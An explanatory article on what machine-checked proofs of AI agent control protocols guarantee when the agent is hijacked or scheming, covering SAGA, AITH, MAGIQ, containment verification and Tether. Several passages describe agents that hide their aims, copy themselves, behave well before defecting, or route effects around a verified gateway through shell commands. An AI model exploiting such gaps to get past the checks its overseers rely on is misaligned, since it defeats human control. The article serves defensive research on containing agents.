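# What formal proofs about AI control protocols guarantee when the agent is the adversary

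## How a protocol proof works and where its assumptions enter

A control protocol is a set of rules that limits or oversees an AI agent. An AI agent here is a generative AI model plus software that lets it use tools to send payments, change files or run code with little supervision. The rules can cover how the agent registers, who may delegate authority to it, which of its actions need approval, what gets logged, and how an overseer withdraws its access. Designers increasingly publish control protocols with machine-checked proofs, in which a computer program either verifies each step of a proof or exhaustively searches a model of the protocol.

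Researchers have built formal models of cryptographic protocols since the early 1980s and have used them to find real flaws. Cortier and Kremer (2017) describe several in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, including a fault in Google's single sign-on protocol that let a dishonest service provider impersonate its users at other providers. These models usually assume an attacker who controls the network. An AI agent working against its overseers would differ from that attacker because it would hold valid credentials and take part in the protocol as a registered party.

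### An owner, an agent, a gateway and a log

In a simple example, a human owner runs an agent that pays suppliers. The agent holds a private signing key, and anyone with the matching public key can check its signatures. The agent has no access to the bank, so it sends signed requests to a gateway, a separate program that holds the bank credentials. For each request, the gateway checks the agent's signature, checks that the owner has signed an approval for that same payment, makes the payment, and writes an entry in a log that the owner can read. If the owner loses confidence in the agent, she tells the gateway to stop accepting its key. All of this assumes complete mediation, which means that every effect the agent can have passes through the gateway.

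Suppose the agent starts to send requests that the owner would never want. One explanation is that an outsider has taken over its behaviour or stolen its key, which makes it a compromised agent. The US standards agency NIST uses the term agent hijacking for a common route: an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an invoice. The other explanation is that nobody has broken in. A scheming agent itself pursues aims that its overseers would reject, and hides this. A similar division appears in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which puts hostile data and planted backdoors in two classes and uncompromised models that nonetheless threaten security, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives, in a third. (That third class is wider than scheming. A model can game a badly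 written objective without hiding anything.)

After a key is stolen, the owner can issue a new one, but a new key for a scheming agent goes back to the party that misused the old one. In a protocol model, the two cases can be identical. Sundararajan and Rithwik (2025), in *Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking protocol*, proved properties of a reconstruction of Apple's system for finding lost devices, and they allowed the attacker to obtain the keys of legitimate parties. They point out that this one modelling step covers both a party that colludes with the attacker and a party that the attacker has seized. The same holds for the gateway, because a signature in the model is a term with only two arguments, a message and a key, and doesn't record who wanted the message signed or why. Either way, the model contains an insider, a party with valid credentials that may be dishonest.

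A hijacker who steers the agent through planted text may never see the agent's signing key. Giving the hijacker the key in the formal model is therefore pessimistic but sensible, because a hijacker with the key can sign anything they could have persuaded the agent to sign.

### Four ingredients and a checker

The *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial* explains that a formal model is meant to turn "the protocol is secure" into a mathematical statement that is either true or false. Whoever writes that statement chooses all four of its parts.

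A protocol proof starts with a model that gives each party a script. In the Tamarin tool, for example, the script is a set of rules that rewrite the state of the system. A rule can fire when its preconditions are present, and firing it changes the state and records an event. The gateway's main rule would require a payment request with a valid signature from the agent and an approval of the same payment with a valid signature from the owner, and it would record the event Executed(p) for payment p. An honest party in such a model does only what its script contains. The model leaves out the operating system under the gateway and the engineer who restarts it unless somebody writes them in.

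The model next defines the attacker, who may do anything within stated limits, while the other parties follow a script. Those limits and the list of trusted parties make up the threat model.

The third ingredient is a set of idealized primitives. The model treats signatures, encryption, hashes or protected keys as flawless and replaces the algorithms with a few equations. For example, one equation makes verification succeed on a signature made with the matching private key.

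Last is the specification, the property to prove. For the gateway a natural choice is that every executed payment had an earlier approval:

for all p and i: Executed(p) at time i ⇒ there is a time j < i with Approved(p) at time j.

This is a trace property, which *CRYPTOVAMPIRE* (Jeanteur, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) describes as a guarantee about a single run of the system. Trace properties can express secrecy, authentication and the order of events. The paper contrasts them with equivalence properties, which concern whether an attacker can tell two versions of the system apart. The formula above holds even if the gateway pays the same invoice ten times on one approval, so anyone who wants only one payment per approval has to state that requirement explicitly.

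The checker removes a large source of mistakes by verifying each inference without skipping cases. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, already warned that informal security arguments for complex protocols are prone to error. But the checker verifies only the inferences from the four ingredients to the conclusion, and cannot check whether the ingredients match the gateway that actually runs. Blanchet (2023), in *CryptoVerif*, likewise says that a property his tool proves does hold, whatever hints the user supplies, given the assumptions about the cryptographic primitives.

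*Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) describes two ways the choice of model can go wrong. If the model omits a detail that a real attack needs, the analysis misses the attack and still produces a clean proof. If the model gives the attacker too much power, the analysis reports attacks that could never happen in deployment. This second error wastes time, but somebody usually notices it.

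### The Dolev-Yao attacker

The standard attacker model comes from a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. It assumes that the encryption functions are unbreakable, that nobody can tamper with the public directory of keys, and that only user X can decrypt what others encrypt for X. Within those limits, the attacker obtains every message on the network and can start or receive conversations. In the paper's first example, the attacker learns a secret without breaking any cryptography. A sends B a secret M, encrypted for B, and B replies with M encrypted for the sender. The attacker Z intercepts the first message and resends it under Z's own name. B follows the protocol and returns M encrypted for Z.

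Dolev and Yao cancelled encryption operators against decryption operators to work out what their attacker could learn. Later authors write the attacker's powers as deduction rules. The table gives the usual rules in Moran's notation, with a signing rule described in *Deciding security properties for cryptographic protocols. Application to key cycles* (2007).

| If the attacker holds | the attacker obtains |
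|---|---|
| M₁ and M₂ | the pair (M₁, M₂) |
| the pair (M₁, M₂) | M₁, and also M₂ |
| M and a shared key k | senc(M, k), the encryption of M under k |
| senc(M, k) and k | M |
| M and the public key pk_X | penc(M, pk_X), the encryption of M for X |
| penc(M, pk_X) and the private key sk_X | M |
| M and the signing key sk_X | sign(M, sk_X), X's signature on M |

The attacker can apply the rules in any order, as often as needed. Cortier and Kremer give an example in which the attacker starts with the pair (k₁, k₂), the pair (k₃, a), and a secret n encrypted under the combined key (k₁, k₃). The attacker splits the two pairs to get k₁ and k₃, pairs those to form the combined key, and uses it to decrypt n. In this model, a protocol keeps n secret if the attacker cannot derive it by applying the rules in any run.

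In the gateway example, a network attacker sees the agent's signed request for payment 1 and wants one for payment 2. Only the last rule in the table creates a new signature, and it needs the agent's signing key. No rule extracts a signing key from a signature, so the attacker can block or replay the old request but cannot produce the new one. This argument is the core of many authentication proofs.

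If the attacker also holds the agent's signing key, one use of the last rule produces a valid signature on any request. The proof that the agent's requests come from an honest agent then no longer applies because its premise is false, even though the cryptography still works. The attacker still lacks the owner's key and so cannot sign her approvals.

The list of rules is also closed, so the attacker can do nothing that isn't on it. *Symbolic Parallel Composition for Multi-language Protocol Verification* (2025) states that an event such as guessing a key, which has a negligible probability in reality, is therefore impossible in this model. The attacker has unlimited computing power, as Cortier and Kremer note, but can use it only to apply the listed rules.

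The classical model includes insiders. Dolev and Yao's attacker is explicitly a legitimate user of the network, and the attack on their first example depends on it. *On the Security of Ping-Pong Protocols* (Dolev, Even and Karp, 1982) also allows the attacker to be a legitimate user, but it assumes that neither of the two people whose secret is at stake is an attacker. It therefore covers an insider who attacks other people's conversations, but with the gateway, the agent is a party to the conversation at stake. Modern proofs include similar restrictions as honesty conditions. In Tamarin Prover's *Initial Example*, for instance, a client's key stays secret provided that the server is not compromised.

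Whether a protocol counts as secure can depend on such a restriction. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol of 1978, two parties exchange encrypted random numbers to convince each other of their identities. Gavin Lowe published an attack on it in 1996. A starts a session with a dishonest party C. C decrypts A's first message, re-encrypts it for B, and passes B's reply back to A, who unwittingly decrypts B's random number and sends it to C. C can then complete the session with B, who believes that the other party is A. Including B's name in the second message fixes the protocol. Lowe had changed the threat model, since Needham and Schroeder had restricted themselves to parties "that choose to communicate securely", and Cortier and Kremer concede that one may debate whether his finding counts as an attack at all. They add that the old assumption may have been reasonable in 1978 but no longer is,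 because computers run malware and people connect to malicious servers.

### Bit strings instead of terms

The Dolev-Yao approach belongs to the symbolic model, in which messages are algebraic terms and cryptography is assumed to work perfectly. Cryptographers mostly use the computational model, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any probabilistic program that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time. Such an attacker can try anything a computer can do in that time, including guessing, so the proof bounds the probability of success instead of ruling success out.

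Blanchet describes the usual form of the argument, a sequence of games. The first game is the protocol itself with an attacker trying to break it. Each later game makes a small change to the previous one, and the resulting change in the attacker's chance of success is easy to bound. One step might replace the signature check with a check that the agent signed the message earlier, which makes a difference only if the attacker has forged a signature. In the last game, the attacker's chance is obvious, and it is generally zero. Adding up the bounds on these changes gives a bound on the attacker's chance in the first game.

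The computational model is closer to real execution than the symbolic model, but proofs in it are harder to automate. A symbolic proof does not in general carry over to it, and Jeanteur and colleagues point out that attackers may break a symbolically secure protocol through weaknesses in the actual cryptography. Using the computational model does not by itself protect against a dishonest agent. The standard assumption about signatures is that an attacker without the key has almost no chance of forging one, which does not rule out an agent signing a harmful request with its own key.

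### What the tools check

Six tools come up repeatedly in work on control protocols.

- Tamarin takes a symbolic model of the parties, an attacker and a property, and looks for either a proof or a concrete attack, as the Tamarin Prover manual explains.
- ProVerif also checks symbolic models. It translates the protocol and the attacker into logical clauses and searches them for a way to violate the property.
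- CryptoVerif builds and checks sequences of games in the computational model.
- TLA+ is a language for describing a system as states and steps. One program explores the states of a finite instance, and another checks written proofs.
- Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against the conditions that the programmer states for it.
- Lean is a general proof assistant, which checks a proof of any theorem that its user can state. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, mentions its use to formalize key properties of Cedar, an authorization language that Amazon Web Services uses.

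Tamarin and ProVerif have a built-in Dolev-Yao attacker. TLA+, Dafny and Lean don't, so a proof in one of them includes only the attacker its author defined, if any.

Protocols described as "verified" also differ in how much the verification covers. Some tools explore only what can happen in a fixed number of sessions, where a session is one run of the protocol by its parties. Moran's checks are of this kind, with strict limits on sessions, participants and messages. If such a search finds no violation with two agents and three payment requests, it rules out violations within those limits, but not an attack that needs a fourth request.

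A proof for unlimited sessions covers any number of requests, but the search for one may never finish. Cortier and Kremer show that secrecy is decidable when the number of sessions has a fixed limit, meaning that an algorithm always reaches an answer, and undecidable when it does not. Tamarin can therefore run forever on a secure protocol, and its users then guide the proof by hand. Engineers often stop after a bounded search. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) includes several database logging protocols that had been heavily model-checked in TLA+ but not proved correct until AI agents constructed machine-checked proofs.

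Removing the limit on sessions does not change the rest of the threat model. A theorem that covers unlimited payments can still assume that the agent honestly follows a script. An alternative is to give the attacker the agent's key and prove whatever properties still hold. A critic could object that both models omit machines the real agent runs on and effects it has. People who disagree about what these proofs are worth often disagree about which side of the modelled boundary the agent is on, and a proof checker does not settle that.

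## The case for proofs against a network attacker

To misuse the gateway in the payment example, an agent needs a request that the gateway will accept. If a proof shows that the agent cannot forge the owner's approval, pose as another agent or reuse an old approval, then the agent can cause only payments that the owner approved, whatever its motives. Overseers who cannot tell whether an agent is scheming can still limit the damage in advance by choosing how much authority to give it.

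The argument also holds for groups of dishonest agents. If they pool their keys, they can make any request that one of them could have made alone, but unforgeable signatures keep them from making any others. The argument depends on complete mediation and a correctly working gateway, and it does not address how much harm an agent can do within its authority.

The approval property stated earlier rules out forgery but permits repeat payments, so ruling out replay takes a stronger property. In 1997 Gavin Lowe ranked definitions of authentication by strength. Under one of the strongest, injective agreement, each run the gateway completes must match a separate run that the agent began with the same data. A proof of injective agreement excludes replay, but a proof of a weaker property may not, and that property may also be called authentication.

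Symbolic proofs have a good record on ordinary protocols. In 2016, a team modelled a draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin and found that an attacker could impersonate a client under a proposed feature. The designers changed the draft before publishing the standard, which now protects much of the web's traffic. Another team used Tamarin on the 5G authentication standard and found in 2018 that the protocol met some of its goals only under assumptions the standard did not state. Both protocols protect honest parties from outsiders, so this record applies to dishonest agents only if the argument about limited authority holds.

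### SAGA: a registry, one-time keys and tokens

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies that argument to agents that talk to each other. Its system lets users control which other agents can contact their own agents, and how often. A central registry called the Provider keeps a record of every user and agent. Only a person can open a user account, and an outside identity service confirms that they are one. Only a user can register an agent. The user signs the agent's record, then the Provider signs it.

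Each agent has a contact policy, a list of rules that match the names of other agents and set a budget for each. In SAGA's example policy, Alice's calendar agent has a budget of 15, other calendar agents at her company have 10, and the company's remaining agents have 25. The most specific matching rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15 rather than 25. An agent that matches no rule gets no access.

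When agent B wants to contact agent A, the protocol runs as follows.

1. B asks the Provider for access to A. The Provider checks A's contact policy and what remains of B's budget.
2. If both allow contact, the Provider gives B a one-time key for A and lowers B's budget by one. A's owner created this key in advance, and A holds the secret half.
3. B sends the one-time key to A. Each agent combines its own secret with the other's public key to compute a shared key that nobody else can work out.
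4. A creates an access token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and B's public key. It encrypts the token under the shared key and sends it to B.
5. B attaches the token to every request. A checks that it issued the token to B, that the token has not expired and that B has not used up the quota.

The Provider takes no part in the conversation itself. B returns to it only when the token runs out.

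SAGA's threat model includes dishonest registered agents as well as outsiders, and it gives the adversary five capabilities.

| | The adversary can | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | create agents and register them | other users' contact policies, token limits, and blocking |
| C2 | take over a legitimate agent | one key at a time, and the token's expiry and quota |
| C3 | make an agent copy itself | the copy cannot register, so it has only its parent's identity and keys |
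| C4 | pass an agent's keys and tokens to another agent | the second agent can do only what the first could |
| C5 | try to create many identities | human verification of every user account |

For C2, SAGA concedes that a compromised agent "assumes the identity of legitimate agent A" and may reach anyone on A's contact list. Every signature still verifies, and the other agents cannot detect the compromise cryptographically.

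SAGA's designers also implemented eight attacks and ran them against it. Seven failed outright. In these, the hostile agent had no valid certificate, had neither key nor token, presented an expired token, passed off another agent's signed record as its own, used another agent's token, tried to contact an agent whose policy excluded it, or tried to register copies of itself. In the eighth, the hostile agent had a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until the token expired. The conference slides by Syros and colleagues count all eight as mitigated, but in the eighth, which is the closest to a scheming agent, mitigation means limiting how many requests the agent can make and how long it has to make them.

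### What ProVerif checked and what it did not

According to the same slides, Syros and colleagues modelled the protocol in ProVerif and in Verifpal, another tool for symbolic models. They proved authentication of agent registration, and both authentication and secrecy of agent communication, against a Dolev-Yao attacker. They list defence against prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, as a non-goal.

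The proved properties do not include contact policies, budgets, quotas or expiry times. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in SAGA, which has ProVerif proofs for the basic security of messages but no security model for defining and enforcing policies. Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru worked on both MAGIQ and SAGA. The limits in the table above therefore rest on written argument and the eight tests. Authentication supports these limits, because a budget for B means little if other agents can pass as B, but nobody has derived the limits from authentication in ProVerif.

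### A bound of 150 requests

SAGA's own example values show what the limits amount to. Let b be the number of one-time keys that A's policy allows B, and q the number of requests that each token permits. Until A's owner renews the budget, the number N of requests that A accepts from B satisfies

N ≤ b × q.

Alice's calendar agent has b = 15, and the designers set q = 10 in their task tests, so N is at most 15 × 10 = 150. N is smaller if tokens expire early. Copies of B do not increase N, because they share B's identity and draw on the same budget. If A's owner notices a problem after 43 requests and blocks B, the Provider issues no more keys. Even if A kept accepting the current token, B could make only seven more requests.

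The bound limits the number of requests but not their content. If A also refused any payment above $200, the total loss could not exceed $30,000, but A would have to enforce that limit itself because SAGA does not. One request is enough to cause some harms, such as leaking a password.

The bound also depends on identities being scarce, because each agent that matches a rule has its own budget. Ten agents with Alice's terms could make 1,500 requests between them, so the human check at registration is as important as the arithmetic.

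A tighter quota adds delay. To make m requests, B has to obtain a token ⌈m/q⌉ times, and each time takes a round trip to the Provider plus about 7 milliseconds of cryptography. Cutting q from 10 to 5 would lower the bound to 75 and double the number of round trips. The added delay seems acceptable, because Syros and colleagues measured an overhead below 0.6% of the time that the language models spent on the test tasks.

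### AITH: five theorems and a simulation

*AITH* (AI Trust Handshake; Chen, 2026) deals with what a human delegates to an agent. The human signs one delegation certificate, using a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. A component called the Boundary Engine then runs six checks on each operation. The checks enforce hard constraints and rate limits and flag operations that need a human decision. They involve no cryptography, so the engine can run 4.7 million of them a second. If the human revokes the certificate, the revocation spreads within one second. A chain of hashes makes later changes to the log detectable.

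Chen reports five security theorems, all verified in Tamarin under the Dolev-Yao model. Against that attacker, the theorems should mean that nobody on the network can forge a certificate or alter one to widen the agent's authority. It is harder to assess what they add about the Boundary Engine, whose checks are ordinary program logic. That depends on how the Tamarin model represents the engine and which parties it lets the attacker corrupt. Readers have to get the model from Chen to inspect it or rerun the proofs, which removes one of the main advantages of a machine-checked proof.

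Chen also simulated 100,000 operations, of which 79.5% went ahead autonomously, 6.1% went to a human and 14.4% were blocked. These figures come from applying one set of rules to one simulated workload, not from the theorems, and they would change with a different workload or different thresholds. They also don't show that the 79,500 autonomous operations were harmless. The simulation gives a sense of the human effort involved, since a reviewer spending one minute on each of the 6,100 escalated operations would need more than 100 hours.

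Chen also had several AI models adversarially audit the design over five rounds and fixed 12 vulnerabilities. This is useful evidence, though of yet another kind, because an audit can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain.

### MAGIQ: policy limits inside the theorem

Avizeh and colleagues set out to prove the part that SAGA supports only with informal argument. They use universal composability, a framework for proofs in the computational model that compares a protocol with an imaginary referee who does the same job perfectly. In MAGIQ, the referee lets two agents talk only if their owners have authorized it, keeps their messages private, counts those messages and ends the session when a budget runs out. The theorem shows that no efficient observer can tell the real protocol from the referee's version, except with negligible probability. Exceeding a budget in the real protocol would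 reveal the difference, so the theorem rules that out too. Unlike the results for SAGA and AITH, this written proof is not machine-checked.

The security definitions are correspondingly broader. They cover confidentiality, mutual authentication and message integrity, which here includes protection against replay and reordering. Another property, accountability, means that anyone can verify which agent sent a message and which user owns that agent, so a dishonest agent cannot attribute its own messages to another agent after an incident. The last property, authorization soundness, covers the owners' contact lists and their budgets for sessions, messages and time.

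MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. A hash function H is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. For a budget of three messages, the agent starts from a value s₀ and computes s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂). The user's software signs s₃ together with the number 3. The agent's first message reveals s₂, and the recipient checks that H(s₂) = s₃. The second message reveals s₁ and the third reveals s₀, so the agent has nothing to attach to a fourth. The real chains also include the session and the other agent's name, so an agent cannot use the same chain twice.

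The policy works only if someone checks that it is followed. Avizeh and colleagues state that it holds if at least one of the two agents in a session is honest. If one agent's budget is 20 messages and the other's is 10, the limit is 10, but two dishonest agents can ignore both budgets.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker corrupts agents before the protocol starts. This assumption suits a scheming agent well, because a corrupted agent in such a model may follow the rules for any length of time before breaking them. An agent that behaves well for months and then acts against its owner therefore counts as corrupted from the beginning. The assumption does not cover an agent that an outsider hijacks halfway through a session.

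### Limits for a fast agent that can delegate

All three designs combine time limits with use limits, and the difference between them matters when the agent is fast. A person can do very little with a credential that lasts one minute, but an agent that makes 100 requests a second can use it 6,000 times. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports a proof by Parakhin that under time limits the number of unauthorized operations can grow in proportion to v × TTL, where v is the agent's speed and TTL is the credential's lifetime. With a limit of n uses, the number is at most n at any speed. Parakhin's comparison found 120 times fewer unauthorized operations with use limits. By this reasoning, SAGA's quota protects more than its expiry time does. AITH takes one second to revoke access, so its rate limits would have to contain what a fast agent does in that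 second.

Delegation can undo these limits if an agent can hand out more authority than it has. *Bounded Agents* (2026) presents a theorem that the "blast radius", roughly the damage a compromised agent could do, does not increase with each delegation. In the payment example, an agent that can pay only three named suppliers could not create a helper that pays anyone else. The system also blocks forbidden pairs of actions within one session, which a simple request count cannot do. It treats everything a model writes as data and never as authorization. However, its threat model assumes that the adversary cannot operate across sessions, which is a strong assumption for an agent that keeps notes or files between them.

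### The parties each system trusts

These guarantees move trust away from the agent and place it in other people and programs.

| System | What has to be honest or work correctly |
|---|---|
| SAGA | The Provider, which may be curious but must follow the protocol; the certificate authority; the identity service; the users; and, for token limits, the receiving agent |
| AITH | Chen's abstract names the attacker but no trusted parties. The design appears to need at least a correct Boundary Engine and a safe signing key for the human |
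| MAGIQ | The users; the certificate authority; a Provider that follows the protocol; a shared clock; the user's signing software, protected by trusted hardware; and one of the two agents in a session |
| *Bounded Agents* | The identity provider, the component that decides on requests, the gateway that enforces the decisions, the signed policy settings, the approval service and the audit store |

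An advantage of this approach is that most of these are conventional software or institutions, and engineers know more about securing those than about securing a language model's motives. But every agent in SAGA depends on the Provider, which makes it a single point of failure. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a Provider that departs from the protocol can undermine SAGA's main protections. The paper's most thorough remedy replicates the Provider so that a minority of corrupted copies cannot control it, but throughput on the most common requests falls to about 1% of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider keeps about 95% of the throughput, but can only detect, not prevent, most kinds of misconduct.

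Formal work can also establish which trust assumptions a design needs. *I-HITL* (2026) studies protocols in which a human must approve an agent's action, and adds a trusted entity that can keep secrets and perform cryptography. It proves exactly which communication channels between that entity and the other parties make a secure protocol possible. The entity helps only if the adversary cannot act in its place. According to the paper, whether this holds in practice depends on the device (for instance, whether someone can extract its key) and on whether the human tries to delegate approval to the agent.

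## The case for proofs that assume nothing about the agent

A proof that nobody can forge the owner's approval does not cover what the gateway does with requests that really come from the agent. Some researchers therefore prove properties of the gateway itself and let the agent send it anything. In the payment example, the agent's next request could name any payee and any amount, carry a valid signature, and follow any earlier requests. If the gateway's program stays within the owner's policy for every sequence of such requests, the guarantee holds whether the agent is honest, hijacked or scheming, and however clever it is.

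These proofs do not assume that the agent is honest. Two dishonest agents can ignore MAGIQ's budgets, but a verified gateway keeps its own count, so its limits hold even if every agent it serves is dishonest. However, the proof covers only effects that pass through the gateway, and only rules that a program can check.

### From reference monitors to guaranteed safety

The idea comes from operating systems, which have long treated the programs they run as potentially hostile. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists his three criteria for it as non-bypassable, tamper-proof and verifiable. For the gateway, non-bypassable means complete mediation, tamper-proof means the agent cannot change the gateway's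 code or policy, and verifiable means the gateway is simple enough for someone to establish that it works. Li and colleagues also apply the criteria to rules written into an agent's prompt, such as an instruction never to pay a new supplier, and find that such rules meet none of the three.

Verifiability was the difficult criterion, because proofs about real software took experts years. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could remove this obstacle. People would not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a much simpler program can check the proof.

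David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a wider programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world that the AI acts on, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The world model makes the programme far more ambitious than a reference monitor. We can prove that a payee is on an approved list using only the list and the gateway's code, but proving that the payment harms nobody would take a model of suppliers, banks and much else.

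Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this programme since 2024, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement has become less likely.

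ARIA also dropped its plan to fund specialized machine learning and moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose AI models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme now focuses on verifying security-critical software and ends in late 2027.

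This narrower aim looks achievable. Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Ammann points out that as proofs become easier to produce, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

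### A theorem about any agent

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the reference monitor idea to what they call the containment layer, the software that turns an AI model's outputs into actions. They argue for this approach because safety training, interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning all depend on facts about what the model has learned, and nobody can formally verify those facts. Engineers in other fields rely on fail-safes that work whatever has gone wrong. For example, a nuclear reactor's control rods drop under gravity when the operators lose active control.

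The proof uses the Dafny verifier. In the Dafny code, the AI model is a procedure with a name and a return type but no body. When Dafny checks the code that calls this procedure, it assumes nothing about the result except its type, so it has to prove each claim for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this havoc semantics.

The return type is a fixed list of typed actions, such as a request to read a file. The agent can fill in an action's arguments however it likes, but it cannot request a kind of action that isn't on the list. The containment layer responds to each action with a boundary event, which is the layer's actual effect on the outside world. If the layer rejects the action, it emits an event that has no effect.

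In each step, the agent issues an action a, the layer emits an event e, and the system moves from state s to state s′. A safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. Because the state can include a history, the policy can limit totals across actions as well as single actions.

Moon and Varshney describe the layer twice, first as an abstract machine M, which is a short statement of what a safe layer may do, and then as a concrete machine I, which follows the steps of the real software. They prove that M satisfies the policy, which is easier than proving it for I directly, and then show that I refines M, which requires three conditions to hold.

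1. The starting states of M and I match.
2. Whenever M and I are in matching states and I takes a step on action a, M can take a step on the same action. The two events match, and so do the two new states.
3. For each matched pair of steps, if the step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, then the step of I satisfies the concrete policy Π_I.

The soundness theorem shows that if M satisfies its policy on every step for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever strategy the agent follows.

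The proof is a short induction on the steps of any run of I, with any agent. By condition 1, the two machines start in matching states. By condition 2, each step of I has a matching step of M, so M has a run with exactly the actions the agent chose. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so this run is safe, and by condition 3 the run of I is safe too.

A strategy here is any rule, random or not, that picks the next action from the history so far. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, and an agent's intelligence affects only which sequence it picks.

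The theorem itself covers only modelled events, but a corollary extends it to the real world. If every externally visible effect of the deployed system corresponds to a modelled event, then every such effect satisfies the policy. This premise is complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Dafny does not check it, and whether real agents meet it is an empirical question.

### One permitted read and one refused

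Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. Their policy lets the agent read a file only if its path is under a configured workspace folder, call a tool only if the tool is on an approved list, and take another step only while it is within its step limit. Suppose the workspace folder is /work/invoices, the agent has steps left, and it asks for two files.

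| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | read /work/invoices/march.txt | read /home/owner/passwords.txt |
| Does the path start with /work/invoices? | yes | no |
| Boundary event | a read of that file | an event with no effect |
| Recorded list of reads | gains the path | stays the same |
| Why the step satisfies the policy | the path is under the workspace folder | no read took place |

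The agent is free to make the second request as often as it likes. The theorem constrains the third row of the table, where the layer acts, and leaves the first row entirely open. One consequence that Dafny checks is that at every point i of a run, and for every recorded read j,

StartsWith(read_paths_i[j], workspace_root).

This is a statement about the text of a path. The file the path leads to depends on the operating system, which the model does not include.

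Moon and Varshney ran their pipeline, in which language models wrote the specifications and proofs, four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof and took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow, so a team could recheck the proof after every change to the code. But PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and the verified interface has only four kinds of action. They name larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, as the next test.

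Dafny also compiles the verified code to Python, the language the agent runs in. Moon and Varshney gave the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This usefully tests the translation, but the theorem concerns the concrete machine I, not the running Python program.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Moon and Varshney list three ways in which a deployed system could still fail. First, the refinement proof could fail, but Dafny would report that before anyone deployed the system. Second, an effect could bypass the modelled interface, for instance through a direct call to the operating system. Third, the policy could allow something its author meant to forbid. Only the last two can happen after the proof succeeds, and neither is an error in the proof.

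The more the interface's actions can do, the less the theorem guarantees. Moon and Varshney warn that including a general shell command as an action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". If the policy permits Run(command) for any command, the theorem still holds, but it establishes only that the layer ran commands when the agent asked it to. It no longer limits which files the agent reads, because a command can read files without any read action. Restricting the permitted commands helps only to the extent that the policy can determine in advance what each command will do.

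This limit is serious because coding agents do much of their work through a shell. The approach fits the payment agent much better, since a request to pay a named supplier a stated amount is already a narrow action with checkable arguments.

Even with a narrow interface, the proof cannot cover some properties. A policy can require that a payment goes to a listed supplier and stays under $200, but not that the invoice is genuine or that the agent described it truthfully, because those depend on what the agent's words mean. Moon and Varshney exclude such properties from the start and recommend combining their method with sandboxes and with methods that work on the model itself.

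They also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions any model could choose. It is less convincing for a deployment, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the layer if one exists.

### Tether: a verified policy for agents with a shell

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shell problem by running a command in a disposable copy of the file system instead of predicting its effects from its text. Tether holds back any network requests and records the command's calls to the operating system. From these calls it infers a list of abstract actions, which fall into eleven kinds, including read, copy and upload. A policy engine checks the list. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real system. Otherwise, it discards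 them.

The engine attaches a confidentiality label to each file, from Public to Secret, and updates the labels as data moves. In the paper's main example, an agent may read a sensitive inventory and upload a public status report to a website, but must not upload the inventory. The agent runs three commands.

1. It uploads report.txt. The file is Public, so the engine permits the upload.
2. It copies the inventory over report.txt. The engine permits this and changes the label of report.txt to Sensitive.
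3. It runs the first command again. The engine now refuses, because the rule for uploads requires a Public file.

A fixed list of permitted commands could not distinguish the first upload from the second, because the text of the two commands is identical. The labels also stay with the data through any number of intermediate copies.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean and proved two groups of results there. The first concerns policies in general. For example, adding a permissive rule can never override another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. The second group consists of seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy that they used in their experiments. One is that data labelled Secret can reach only local hosts. To prove that a policy is safe, they show that

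for every finite sequence of abstract actions, running the sequence under the policy never ends in a bad state.

In Tether's threat model, the agent can choose any sequence, as in *Containment Verification*. It also knows the whole policy, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

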